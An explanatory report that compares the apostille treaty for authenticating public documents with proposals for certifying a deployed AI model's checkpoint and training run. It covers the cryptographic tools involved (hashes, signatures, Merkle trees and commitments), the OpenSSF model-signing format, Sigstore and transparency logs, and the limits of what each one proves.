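# Apostilles for AI models: certifying which checkpoint and training run a deployed model came from

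## What has to be certified when a model is deployed

An AI language model consists of a large file of numbers set by training, called weights, and software that uses them to produce answers. The company that trained the model often keeps the file on its own machines and sells access, so outsiders see only a programming interface, a model name, and whatever the company publishes. Certifying a deployed model means giving those outsiders grounds to believe a statement about where it came from. An apostille does roughly the same for paper documents. It is a one-page certificate by which one state tells another that the signature on a public document is genuine. No scheme for AI models goes by that name, and this report uses the comparison only to test existing proposals.

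A hypothetical developer in one country sells a question-answering service to a hospital group in another. It tells the hospital group and the regulator in that country that the service runs checkpoint C from training run R. The hospital group and the regulator are the relying parties, the people who must decide whether to believe this statement. If the developer signs the statement, it becomes an attestation. The statement combines several claims, and separating them takes some knowledge of how developers make models.

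### From a training run to a checkpoint

A training run is one execution of the process that turns starting weights and data into a trained model. At each step, the program gives the model a batch of text, measures the model's prediction error, and adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced it. Large runs take hundreds of thousands of steps, and machines fail along the way, so the program regularly saves a copy of the weights to disk, called a checkpoint.

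Resuming a run takes more than the weights. The optimizer, the part of the program that sets the size of each change to the weights, keeps running averages for every weight. With the common Adam optimizer, these averages make up most of a checkpoint, according to Andersen, Shah and colleagues (2026) in *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training*. *LLMTailor* (2026) reports that the whole checkpoint is at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. The training system in *SOLAR* (2026) also restores the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generators and the position in the data. A file with all of this is a full checkpoint, but a service needs only the weights.

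Model development is more complicated than "checkpoint C from run R" suggests. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually open account of six language models, covering 380 published checkpoints and 58 training runs. The team saved a checkpoint of the largest model about every 250 steps but later deleted most of them, usually keeping one in every 5,000 steps. Forty times during the main training, the run went back past its latest checkpoint to an earlier one, usually because the error had suddenly jumped. The longest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or roughly 140 billion tokens (word fragments) of training. The run therefore includes both the chain of segments that led to the final model and the branches that the team abandoned, and a checkpoint from either is, in a sense, "from run R".

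That model also didn't come from one continuous process. Partway through, the team changed the data mix, discarded the optimizer's averages and restarted the step counter. Later it averaged four checkpoints into one, trained the result through four further stages, and made five specialist copies. It merged the specialists into a single model in a few minutes, then trained that model once more on demonstrations. The published logs divide all this into eight runs. If C were the final file, the answer to "which run?" would be the checkpoint's lineage, meaning the training steps and parent models that produced it.

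The specific checkpoint also matters. One checkpoint of the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model scored about 28 percentage points lower than an earlier one on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and about 15 points lower on school mathematics. The next checkpoint tested had recovered, and nothing unusual appeared in the training error.

### From a checkpoint to a service

A checkpoint goes through more steps before it reaches the user, and many of them change the answers. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) lists these steps at length. A developer may fine-tune the checkpoint (train it further on a smaller, specialised data set), distil it (train a smaller model to imitate it) or merge it with others. Developers often also quantize the checkpoint, storing each number with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. The compressed copy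 commonly keeps the original's name.

Compression can barely affect a model's performance or damage it considerably. In a 4-bit format, the largest K2-Horizon model shrinks from 706 to 214 gibibytes, and its average over seven tests falls from 91.7% to 91.2%. The 3.7-billion-parameter model, in a different 4-bit format, drops from 73.2% to 66.3%. A hospital that tested the original version of this smaller model but received the compressed one would have a noticeably worse product under the same name.

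Deployment also involves routing, the rules that decide which model answers a given request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that automatic checks screen every request to the company's Fable models. Some blocked requests, for instance on offensive hacking or parts of biology, go to an Opus model instead. Users of Anthropic's apps see a notice and a label naming the model that answered, while API customers get this switch only if they set it up. Two products can also differ only in their filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes two models with the same capabilities, of which only Fable 5 has classifiers that can decline a request. The claim "Our service runs checkpoint C" may therefore be false for some requests, or it may be true for every request and still be a poor guide to what the user will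 get.

### Hash, signature, Merkle tree, commitment

Four cryptographic tools recur in almost every proposal for certifying models, and each is simple enough to show in miniature.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns any file, whether one word or 700 gigabytes of weights, into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" with a capital begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the developer publishes the hash of C and an auditor computes the same hash from its own copy, the two copies are identical.

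A digital signature ties a statement to whoever holds a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. In a toy version of the RSA scheme, the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is 7. If the hash of the developer's statement is 4, the developer signs it by computing 4⁷ = 16,384, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder, 16. To check the signature, anyone can compute 16³ = 4,096 and divide by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, matching the hash. If someone had altered the statement so that its hash was 5, the check would fail. Real keys are hundreds of digits long to stop outsiders from working out the private key from the public one.

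A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one. Suppose the training data for R is in four files. The developer hashes each file, hashes the first two results together and the last two together, then hashes those two values together to get the root. To prove that file three belonged to the set, the developer gives the auditor the file, the hash of file four, and the joint hash of files one and two. The auditor recomputes the root and checks that it matches the original. Doubling the list adds only one hash to the proof, so nine hashes are enough for K2-Horizon's 380 checkpoints and twenty for a million files. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) proposes structures of this kind so that a developer can later show that its training set did, or did not, include a particular item.

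A commitment is a published fingerprint that fixes data before anyone reveals or checks it. For example, on 1 March the developer publishes the hash of the sentence "R will use 15 trillion tokens" with a long random number attached. In June it reveals the sentence and the number, and anyone can confirm that they match the March hash. Without the random number, a competitor could hash every plausible figure in March and see which one matched.

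All four tools fix what a developer has stated, but none of them shows whether the statement is true, because a developer can hash, sign and commit to a false statement as easily as a true one.

### Five claims in one sentence

The developer's sentence to the hospital and the regulator contains five separate claims:

1. This party signed: the developer itself made the statement.
2. The file is unaltered: the copy that a relying party or its auditor holds is the one the developer signed.
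3. The checkpoint came from this run: C is a product of R.
4. The run was as the developer described it, in its data, its methods and the amount of computation.
5. The service uses this checkpoint: C is what answers the hospital's questions.

Any one of them can be false while the other four are true.

If a thief copies the developer's private key and uses it to issue the statement, the signature will pass the check. Every fact in the statement may be correct, but the developer never made the promise and has no reason to stand behind it. Credentials do leak. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. An attacker could have used such tokens to upload files under other people's names.

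Or the signature is genuine, but someone has tampered with the copy of C that the auditor downloads. The service still runs the real C, but the auditor tests the wrong file. This is the easiest failure to catch, since comparing two hashes exposes it.

A hash authenticates a file but, as Cesarano and Monperrus note, gives no information about the process that produced it. The developer may have carried out R as described and then, by mistake or deliberately, put the label C on a file from another run, perhaps a cheap one that imitated a competitor's model. The signature would still be valid, the copies would match, the account of R would be accurate, and the service would be using the mislabelled file.

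Conversely, C may have come from R, but the paperwork may describe R incorrectly. The developer may have left out a data source or much of the computing. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, expect competitive pressure to push developers towards such under-reporting even without malice. A developer could also sign a false description in good faith, not knowing that someone had interfered with the run. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention press reports from October 2024 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had fired an intern for interfering with a training process.

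Finally, even if everything about C is in order, the service may answer from a different model, such as last month's checkpoint or a smaller model at busy hours. Aguirre and Millet describe a case in which an auditor correctly certifies that a model has some property, but the provider then deploys a different model and users cannot tell. Cryptography also cannot settle whether a 4-bit copy of C still counts as C, so the developer and the relying parties have to agree on that in words beforehand.

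### Who needs which answer

The hospital tested the service in spring and built its procedures around what it saw. It may care very little about R, but it needs to know that the service still uses the version it tested. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a customer that has tuned its instructions, thresholds and safety rules to one model's behaviour. When the provider changes the checkpoint without notice, the customer can roll back everything except the model. Their example is an old one from GPT-4, whose measured accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% within three months, while customers could not choose the earlier version.

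An auditor's report covers one checkpoint. A hospital using the deployed model can rely on the report only if the checkpoint file has not been altered and the service runs that file. If the report also makes claims about the training data, for example that it contained no copyrighted books, those claims also depend on whether the checkpoint came from the stated training run and whether that run was described accurately.

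The regulator in the case has a rule that applies above a certain amount of training computation, so it needs to know that C came from R and how much computation R used. According to Aguirre and Millet, the European Union's AI Act requires providers to state the amount of computing power, but the regulator has to take the providers' word for it. Published documents often lack this information. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 model releases, and only two met their criterion for reporting the computation used in the final training. Several others gave processor-hours or budgets without enough detail to interpret them. All 41 models had public weights, and closed services are unlikely to do better.

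Even a willing developer would need to know what to count. A total for the steps that led to the final K2-Horizon flagship leaves out every abandoned branch. If a rule uses a threshold, someone has to decide whether R includes discarded work, and the developer needs logs good enough to determine how much of it there was.

### Why the record cannot wait

Carrying out R again to check whether it produces C would be enormously expensive, and the regulator would generally get a different file anyway. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the way computers round. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000; adding another 4 again gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel lanes, and the order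 in which they combine the pieces varies.

The differences start tiny but grow. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a result by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit in the starting weights leads to a vastly different final model. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that two runs of the same configuration produce meaningfully different models. So if a second run doesn't reproduce C, that is not evidence that the developer lied. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that nobody can reconstruct the history of a training run afterward, so the record made at the time is the only authoritative account.

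This is true by default, but it can be avoided. The same study of graphics processors reports that the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, is deterministic from end to end. Donaghy and colleagues trained a model of about a billion parameters whose training steps anyone can repeat bit for bit, even on different kinds of hardware, at about five times the cost of ordinary training. Such runs can be checked by replay, which means repeating selected steps to see whether they give the recorded result. But replay still relies on the checkpoints, data, data order and settings that the developer saved during the run.

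That material is easy to lose. The K2 Team deleted most of its checkpoints to save space, which is sensible when each is several times the size of the model. *SwaFlow* (2026), a research release for studying how training unfolds, offers 386 full checkpoints that anyone can resume, but leaves out some that its developers saved. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a Tamil language model project, lost the final checkpoint of its previous model when the machine shut itself down. For the next run, it copied the newest checkpoint elsewhere about every two hours. To answer the regulator's questions about R three years from now, the developer in the invented case has to save the evidence and commit to it while R is still running.

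## How legalisation and the apostille authenticate a document

People in another country still need a reason to trust records from a training run when they know nothing about the person who signed them. Governments have had the same problem with paper documents for far longer, and they have solved part of it. Suppose the hospital group in the invented case also recruits nurses from abroad. One applicant sends a degree certificate from a state university in her country, signed by the registrar and stamped by the university. An employer there would probably accept it without question, but the hospital's personnel office has never heard of the registrar and doesn't know what the real signature looks like.

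An old legal maxim holds that public documents prove their own authenticity. The French law professor Loussouarn (1961) explains in *Explanatory Report*, the official commentary on the apostille treaty, why this works within one country but not abroad. People know the institutions that issue public documents in their own country, but a foreign court would have to judge a document's authenticity on sight, which he thought too heavy a burden.

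### The legalisation chain

The traditional solution is legalisation, in which a series of officials authenticate the document, each vouching for the one before. The route varies between countries. For the nurse it might look like this:

1. The registrar signs the degree certificate.
2. An official at the education ministry compares the signature with a specimen on file and certifies that it is the registrar's.
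3. An official at the foreign ministry, who has specimens from the education ministry, certifies the education official's signature.
4. The embassy of the destination country, which has specimens from the foreign ministry, certifies the foreign ministry official's signature.
5. Some destination countries also want their own foreign ministry to certify the embassy's signature.

Embassies, including the one run by the hospital's government, do not keep samples of every official's signature and stamp, as HCCH's *Apostille Handbook* (2023) explains. HCCH is the Hague Conference on Private International Law, the intergovernmental organisation that drew up the apostille treaty. If, for illustration, 5,000 officials in the nurse's country sign public documents and 100 foreign embassies operate there, direct checking would take 500,000 specimens, and all 100 embassies would have to update their records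 whenever an official retired. If the foreign ministry checks the officials' signatures and the embassies check only the ministry's, the ministry keeps 5,000 specimens and each embassy keeps one, for a total of 5,100.

This saving leaves the nurse with fees to pay and a longer wait. The chain is also weak because each official checks only the signature immediately before. The embassy clerk has never seen the registrar's real signature and doesn't need to. If the education ministry certifies a forged degree, the foreign ministry and the embassy can both do their checks correctly, and the hospital will still receive a forgery with three genuine certificates on it.

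Loussouarn found that in seven countries, including Germany, Great Britain and Norway, diplomats legalising a document could also certify that the official was legally competent to issue it, or even that it was valid under local law. These assurances applied only if the certificate stated that somebody had made an additional search. The treaty leaves them out because national practices differed too much for the drafters to find a common rule.

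### One certificate instead of a chain

In the 1950s the Council of Europe asked the HCCH to simplify legalisation. The delegates wanted to drop the formalities but keep the assurance about where a document came from. They settled on a single certificate from an authority in the document's own country, and a register in which the recipient could check that certificate. According to Loussouarn, telling countries to trust each other's public documents until somebody proved one false would have been too hard on a person who received a doubtful document and had to investigate abroad to disprove it.

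The treaty dates from 5 October 1961 and came into force in 1965. By July 2026 it had 130 parties, as Elbalti notes in *The 1961 HCCH Apostille Convention* (2026). If an existing party objects to a new one, the treaty doesn't apply between those two. HCCH estimates that tens of millions of apostilles are issued each year.

The nurse now makes one visit, to the Competent Authority, the body her country has named to issue apostilles, often a ministry. An official there compares the registrar's signature on her degree certificate with a specimen, fills in the apostille, attaches it to the certificate and records it in a register. The hospital's country must accept the apostille as sufficient authentication, and its embassy has no part in the process.

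Under Article 3, the treaty's central rule, a country may require at most an apostille to establish that the signature, the signer's capacity and the seal are genuine. If a country's law or practice already exempts certain documents from legalisation, it cannot use the treaty to introduce a new formality for them. An earlier draft would have exempted court documents and required a certificate only for administrative and notarial ones. In the commentary, which HCCH reprints in full in its handbook, Loussouarn explains that the delegates dropped this distinction partly because an office that counted as administrative in one country was judicial in another.

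Under Article 4, the apostille goes on the document itself or on an attached slip called an allonge, and follows a standard model. The authority may use its own language, but the title is always in French. A clerk who can't read the rest can still recognise the title and the ten numbered items. The model is a square with sides of at least nine centimetres, though many authorities use a full page. Recipients must not reject an apostille for its size or shape.

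Article 5 allows the signer, or anyone who holds the document, to ask for an apostille. It also exempts the apostille's signature and seal from any further certification. Without this exemption, the hospital might reasonably ask who vouches for the official who signed the apostille, and then who vouches for that person. The hospital can instead check the issuing office and the apostille for itself. Article 6 requires each country to tell the Dutch foreign ministry which offices can issue apostilles, and HCCH publishes the list. Article 7 requires each of those offices to keep a register and confirm, to anyone interested, whether an apostille matches its entry.

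The drafters worried that people, and banks in particular, would keep asking for embassy stamps out of habit or excessive caution. The treaty binds governments and not banks, so Article 9 obliges governments to stop their diplomats from legalising documents that the treaty covers. A bank can still ask for the stamp, but the customer will not be able to get it.

Some countries still use parts of the chain domestically. If the Competent Authority lacks specimens for a type of document, the nurse may first need a professional or regional body to certify hers. HCCH discourages this, partly because an intermediate certificate can leave the recipient unsure which document the apostille relates to.

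For the nurse's degree, the ten items would read roughly as follows:

| No. | Printed item | Entry on the nurse's apostille |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Country | The nurse's own country |
| 2 | has been signed by | The registrar's name |
| 3 | acting in the capacity of | Registrar |
| 4 | bears the seal / stamp of | The university |
| 5 | at | The city where the Competent Authority issues the apostille |
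| 6 | the | The date of issue |
| 7 | by | The Competent Authority, its official, or both |
| 8 | No | The apostille's own number |
| 9 | Seal / stamp | The Competent Authority's seal |
| 10 | Signature | The signature of the Competent Authority's official |

The first four items concern the document and the other six the apostille. None of them identifies the document as a degree certificate or gives the nurse's name, subject or grade. If a dean had signed alongside the registrar, the dean's signature would need its own apostille.

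A paper apostille is physically attached to the document it certifies. The HCCH treats an apostille as invalid once somebody detaches it, and advises authorities to attach it in a way that reveals tampering. If someone moved it to another certificate from the same registrar, all ten entries on the apostille would still be correct.

### The specimen database and the register

A Competent Authority normally keeps a database of specimen signatures, which its officials use to check whether the signature on a document is genuine before they issue an apostille. It normally also keeps a register of the apostilles it has issued, so that recipients can check whether an apostille came from that authority.

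The database may have gaps if it isn't well maintained. A registrar who took up the post last week may not be in it yet, and a forty-year-old certificate may carry a signature that nobody ever filed. In both cases, HCCH advises the authority to contact the institution that issued the document, or its successor, and to refuse the apostille if the origin remains uncertain. In the one-step procedure, the authority's check is the only time anyone compares the registrar's signature with a known example, so a mistake there affects everyone who later relies on the apostille.

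Each brief entry in the register must contain the apostille's number and date, and the name and capacity of the person who signed the document. If the document has a seal but no signature, the entry names the authority that applied the seal. People who ask for a check don't have to explain why. Loussouarn saw little risk of snooping, since a person needs to have seen the document to know what to ask about. An online register weakens that protection, because a stranger can try one number after another. HCCH therefore recommends numbering apostilles out of sequence and requiring users to enter details that only someone with the apostille would know.

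The delegates in 1960 also considered a central office, either for the whole world or for each country, to collect the signatures of all officials who issue apostilles. They thought it too cumbersome for the size of the risk. Loussouarn supported this view by pointing to Germany's earlier agreements with Switzerland, Denmark and Austria, under which thirty years had passed without a single verification. He evidently took this to mean that forgery was rare, but the record would look the same if forgeries were common and nobody checked.

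Sixty years later, in 2021, HCCH surveyed the treaty's parties, and 35% of those that responded said that people checked their register fewer than ten times a year or never. Countries that counted visits to their online registers reported hundreds, thousands or millions a year. Some of the difference may arise because countries with online registers issue more apostilles. But convenience probably explains a good part of it, since a personnel officer who would never write to a foreign ministry may well scan a QR code.

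Online apostille systems are spreading. By January 2026, 59 parties issued electronic apostilles or ran an online register, and 42 of them did both, according to HCCH's *1961 Apostille Convention* (2026). HCCH's *e-APP Notifications* lists nine more updates during 2026, including ones from Rwanda and Cyprus, so the total is probably now above 59.

The forgeries a check can catch depend on what the register holds. If a forger invents an apostille, its number won't be there. But if the forger copies the number, date, name and capacity from a genuine apostille and attaches the copy to a fake degree from the same university, all the details that the treaty requires will match. A picture of the original document in the register would expose the swap, since the recipient could see that the two degrees differ. *The implementation and practical operation of the e-APP* (Gomes de Freitas, 2026) presents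 answers from 47 parties about HCCH's electronic apostille programme. A little over half of those with an online register include a copy of the document. Some countries also mention hash verification as an additional security feature of their electronic apostilles, which can tie an apostille to one exact file much more reliably than a staple ties it to one sheet of paper.

### What an apostille certifies

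An apostille certifies a document's origin by confirming the authenticity of the signature, the capacity in which the signer acted, and the owner of any seal or stamp. In the nurse's case, it confirms that the registrar signed the degree certificate, acting as registrar, and that the stamp is the university's.

An apostille on a diploma does not certify that the graduate passed her exams or attended the university. HCCH gives the example of a birth certificate, on which the name and date of birth could both be wrong even though the apostille is valid. The official who issues the apostille doesn't have to understand the document, as long as the authority can verify who signed it. An expired document can also have an apostille. For example, an apostille on a lapsed provisional court order would certify only that the order came from the court.

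An apostille does not make a defective document valid. A degree certificate with only the registrar's signature would still be defective if the university's rules required two signatures. An apostille also can't turn a private document into a public one. When the British delegate asked what would happen if an official attached an apostille to a private document by mistake, the other delegates agreed that the document would remain private.

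The destination country decides how much the document proves. Its courts and agencies can refuse to admit the degree certificate as evidence, ask for a more recent copy or conclude that somebody has altered it. The drafters didn't fix how strongly an apostille proves even the few things it certifies. Loussouarn explains that they left this to the law that applies in the court where the issue comes up, because only some legal systems have a special procedure for showing that a public document is a forgery.

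The hospital may still have good reason to believe the certificate. The registrar of a state university signs such papers as an official duty, and HCCH accepts that the public nature of a document may imply that its content is true. But that reason comes from the registrar's position and would be just as strong without the apostille, which certifies only that the registrar signed the certificate.

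### Capacity and digital signatures

The least obvious thing an apostille certifies is the capacity in which the signer acted. Suppose the registrar also writes a character reference for a neighbour. The signature is as genuine as the one on the nurse's degree, but the registrar is acting as a private person, so the reference isn't a public document.

Loussouarn distinguishes capacity from competence, which is the legal power to issue a particular document. On that reading, an apostille certifies to the hospital that the signer was the registrar, but not that a registrar is entitled to certify nursing degrees. The HCCH handbook comes closer to merging the two ideas, defining capacity as the position with legal authority to execute the document. The difference matters only when a genuine official exceeds their powers. A cautious recipient would assume the narrower meaning, since the official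 who issued the apostille may have checked only the signer's name and job title.

Digital signatures make it much easier to check who signed a document, because a digital certificate from a recognised body links the signer's public key to a person or institution. HCCH expects that a country with only electronic public documents may no longer need a specimen database, but notes that the Competent Authority may still have to verify the signer's capacity to issue public documents. A personal key identifies the signer but doesn't show whether they currently hold a job that gives them that capacity. If a university registrar retires in June and nobody cancels their key, a degree certificate signed with that key in August will still pass every mathematical test. So will one signed by the university's librarian, who has a valid key but no authority over degrees.

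HCCH recommends digital certificates for institutions instead of individual officers, which gives authorities fewer people to track. The university could keep using its key after the registrar retired, but the recipient would know less about who signed, since anyone at the university with access to the key could have used it.

Some of these advantages disappear before the document reaches the recipient. Gomes de Freitas reports how countries put apostilles on electronic documents, and 42% of the answers are that somebody prints a hard copy. The apostille then goes on the printout, and the recipient can no longer test the original digital signature. Some electronic systems have the same drawback because they preserve the Competent Authority's digital signature but not the one on the underlying document. As with paper, the hospital then has to trust the authority that the registrar signed.

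### Expiry and revocation

An apostille has no expiry date, so one from 1985 is still valid if it is identifiable and still attached to its document. The destination country may require a recent document, such as a new police record, but it cannot reject the apostille because of its age.

Electronic apostilles last just as long, although the digital certificates behind their signatures expire. In HCCH's view, an electronic apostille remains valid if the digital certificate was valid on the day the apostille was issued. HCCH therefore advises authorities to choose signing methods that let people confirm this, perhaps decades later. The treaty sets no minimum period for keeping register entries, but HCCH recommends that authorities keep them for as long as possible.

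A Competent Authority can revoke an apostille under its own country's law, for instance when it discovers an error or a fraud, but the paper looks the same afterwards. The treaty does not oblige the authority to warn people who have already relied on the apostille, and a check under Article 7 only establishes whether the apostille's details match the register. Without a warning, a recipient would learn of the revocation only by checking the register again, and only if the authority had marked or removed the entry.

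### Private documents with official certificates

The treaty covers only public documents, and the law of the country of origin determines which documents are public. A document is generally private if a person signs it in their own name or as a director on behalf of a company. Legal rules about what a private document must contain do not make it public. A developer's statement about its own model would normally be private too.

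Private documents are commonly notarised to get round this. Suppose a company director signs a statement that the company's infusion pumps have passed their safety tests, and a hospital wants proof that the statement is authentic. The director signs in front of a notary, who adds a certificate confirming that the signature is the director's. The certificate is a public document, so the Competent Authority can issue an apostille for it. HCCH considers this route important in practice because it indirectly extends the benefits of the treaty to private documents.

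The hospital then receives the director's statement, the notary's certificate and the apostille. The apostille shows that the notary's signature is genuine and that the notary signed as a notary. The notary's certificate shows that the director signed the statement. Only the director has vouched for the pumps. The Competent Authority has no duty to read the statement, because it authenticates only the certificate.

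Besides a signature, an official certificate can confirm that a copy matches the original, that a document is registered, or that a document existed on a certain date. The last is close to what a published commitment does for data. If a translator swears before a notary that a translation is accurate, the apostille covers the notary's act, not the quality of the translation.

If local law allows it, a notary can certify a private document from another country, such as a director's statement. The apostille will then name the notary's country, so a recipient who reads only its first line could easily misjudge where the statement came from.

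Loussouarn stressed in 1961 that the treaty applies to the certificate and not to the private document it is attached to, and conceded that the distinction "may seem obscure to the uninitiated". Businesses that sell worthless degrees have since exploited it by getting apostilles for certificates attached to the degrees, which can make the degrees themselves look authenticated.

### Fake diplomas

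In some countries the law treats a diploma as a public document because of the university's status. In others it is a private document, and its owner needs an official certificate before an authority can issue an apostille. A customer of a diploma mill, a business that sells academic credentials without requiring study, can use the same procedure. The customer takes the diploma to a notary, who truthfully certifies, for example, that a copy matches the original. The Competent Authority correctly confirms that the notary's signature is genuine and issues the apostille. The HCCH acknowledges that nothing in the treaty prevents this if the notary's certificate is valid.

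A forged degree from a real university poses a somewhat different problem from a diploma mill's degree, which the mill's own staff really did sign. In July 2026 police in Hyderabad arrested a man for allegedly selling fake certificates to people who wanted jobs abroad, and seized 15 forged documents, according to Free Press Journal's *Hyderabad Police Seize 15 Fake Degrees, Arrest 38-Year-Old Man* (2026). An official can catch a forged registrar's signature by comparing it with a specimen or telephoning the university. But if the buyer gets a notary to certify a copy of the forged degree, the Competent Authority will compare only the notary's signature with its specimens, so the forgery passes that check too.

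HCCH replies that an apostille does not certify content and "thus cannot lend legitimacy to fake credentials". This is correct as a statement of law but much less convincing as a claim about what employers believe. HCCH's own advice suggests that it recognises the problem, since its list of practices that may undermine confidence in apostilles includes using one to lend legitimacy to a false document. HCCH calls such use contrary to the treaty, but the treaty contains no penalties and HCCH has no power to police it. Competent Authorities can act under their national law, for example by asking the university to send the diploma directly, refusing the apostille or referring the case for prosecution.

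HCCH also encourages authorities to print a notice on the apostille about its limited effect. The suggested wording includes the sentence "This Apostille does not certify the content of the underlying document." Presumably, some recipients don't already understand this. The notice is optional and must go outside the area with the ten items, where a busy reader is likely to miss it.

There is little direct evidence on how recipients read apostilles. The answers that Gomes de Freitas presents concern electronic apostilles, and they show recipients trusting them too little, rejecting valid ones because they don't know what they are or how to verify them. Only about a third of the responding countries said they offered recipients training or guidance. People who don't recognise a valid apostille probably don't know its exact legal effect, but this doesn't show that they trust apostilles too much.

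The buyers' behaviour is stronger evidence. They spend time, and usually money, on a notary and an apostille, and would have little reason to do so if employers ignored the result. So at least some recipients probably see a government seal attached to a diploma and conclude that the government has approved the diploma. The nurse's prospective employer can avoid this mistake by asking the university whether she graduated. If the employer has never heard of the university, it should also ask the country's education ministry whether the university is allowed to award degrees.

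## Signed models and registers of attestations

Developers can already sign a model roughly the way the registrar signs a degree certificate. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a common format for this called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer describe it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). An OMS signature supports the claims that this party signed and that the file is unaltered, which are two of the five in the developer's sentence. The other three would need signed records about training runs, which are mostly still proposals and prototypes.

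### How a developer signs a model

Checkpoint C would normally be a folder of files. It holds the weights, often in several pieces, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which splits text into the word fragments that the model reads. If the developer signed each file separately, somebody could pair the weights of one release with the tokenizer of another, and every signature would still pass. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends a single signature over the whole collection. OMS does this in four steps:

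1. The signing program computes a hash of each file. If a file is very large, the program can hash pieces of it in parallel.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, the manifest, in a fixed form so that the same files always give the same list.
3. The developer signs the manifest with a private key, and the program saves the signature in a separate file. The model itself doesn't change, so the method works for any model format.
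4. The recipient's program checks the signature, hashes the recipient's own copy of the files and compares the results with the manifest.

If someone changes one number in one of C's thirty weight files, that file's hash won't match and the check will fail, even though the other twenty-nine hashes match.

The signature covers only the files on the list, and the signer can leave files off it. Sigstore's *model_signing*, the manual for the software that most OMS instructions use, includes an example that skips README.md. On Hugging Face, that file holds the model card, the developer's description of the model. If a model is signed this way, someone could rewrite its model card without invalidating the signature.

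It also matters when the developer signs. CoSAI advises signing as early as possible and again at publication, because a dishonest employee could alter the model between the end of training and its release. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. A customer who checks such a signature can rule out later tampering, but can't tell whether anyone altered the model in the weeks before signing.

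CoSAI also claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures", but cites no legal authority for this. A signature might clear a developer if someone else had altered the model, but if the signed model was faulty, the signature would help a claimant prove who released it.

### What a stranger learns from the key

OMS accepts bare keys, self-signed certificates, company certificates and Sigstore identities. The check in step four is much the same for all of them, but an auditor who has never dealt with the developer will learn very different things about who signed C depending on which one was used.

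A public key alone doesn't identify its holder. If the signatures on C and the previous release both verify with the same public key, the auditor knows that the same key holder signed both. To know that the key holder is the developer, the auditor has to get the public key in a way that an impostor couldn't imitate, for example by collecting it in person.

A self-signed certificate adds a name to a key, but the signer chooses the name, so anyone can make one in the developer's name. On its own, it gives a stranger no more evidence of who signed than a bare key would.

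An issuing office, inside or outside the company, issues a company certificate to state that the key belongs to the named signer. The auditor then needs both a reason to trust that office and a genuine copy of the office's own certificate. This is difficult when, as in NVIDIA's instructions, the customer downloads the model, the signature and the certificate from the company's own servers. An attacker who controlled those servers could replace all three with a matching set, and the customer would notice only by comparing the certificate with an older copy or one from another source.

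Sigstore is an open-source project that lets people sign files without keeping a long-term private key. The signer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. A certificate service then issues a short-lived certificate that links a new key to that account, and the program signs the manifest with the key. This removes the risk of a stolen long-term key, but a thief who takes over the account can still sign. The auditor learns which account signed and which company confirmed the login. An email address at the developer's own internet domain is fairly good evidence of who controls the account, but an ordinary webmail address provides almost no evidence.

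To check a Sigstore signature, an auditor has to enter the expected account and login provider, and so must already know which account the developer uses. Josefsson (2026) made a similar complaint on a security mailing list, suggesting that the way PGP, an older system for signing email and software, distributes public keys has a bad reputation partly because PGP attempts the task at all, while its newer competitors have given up on it. The apostille treaty addresses the problem with a published list of Competent Authorities, but there seems to be no comparable list of AI developers' keys.

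Under CoSAI's claimant model, recipients decide whose statements to trust, and trust a signer less if a statement turns out to be false. This could work for a technology company that downloads hundreds of models and can drop a bad supplier. It suits the hospital much less, because the hospital depends on one developer and may never find out that a statement about run R was false.

### What a transparency log can detect

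Sigstore also records each signing in Rekor, a public transparency log. The log is a Merkle tree that grows as entries arrive. According to *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), Sigstore's guide to a recent version of the software, the program checks a proof that the signing is in the log. As with training file three in the earlier example, the proof is a few hashes that connect the entry to the root.

Outsiders can also check that nobody has rewritten the log. Suppose it has four entries, and a monitor has saved their root, A. Four more entries arrive, with a joint hash B, and the new root is the hash of A and B together. The operator gives B to the monitor, who confirms that A and B produce the new root. If the operator had altered or removed one of the first four entries, they would not. The treaty doesn't require anything like this for a Competent Authority's register, so an official could delete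 an entry without leaving a sign visible to outsiders.

Suppose a thief takes over the developer's account and signs a tampered copy of C. If the thief keeps the signing out of the log, recipients will have no proof of entry and their check will fail. If the signing is in the log, the check will pass, but the developer can find the entry and warn people, provided that somebody at the company is monitoring the log. According to the software guide, signers should monitor the log for their own identity, and Sigstore is developing a tool to do this automatically.

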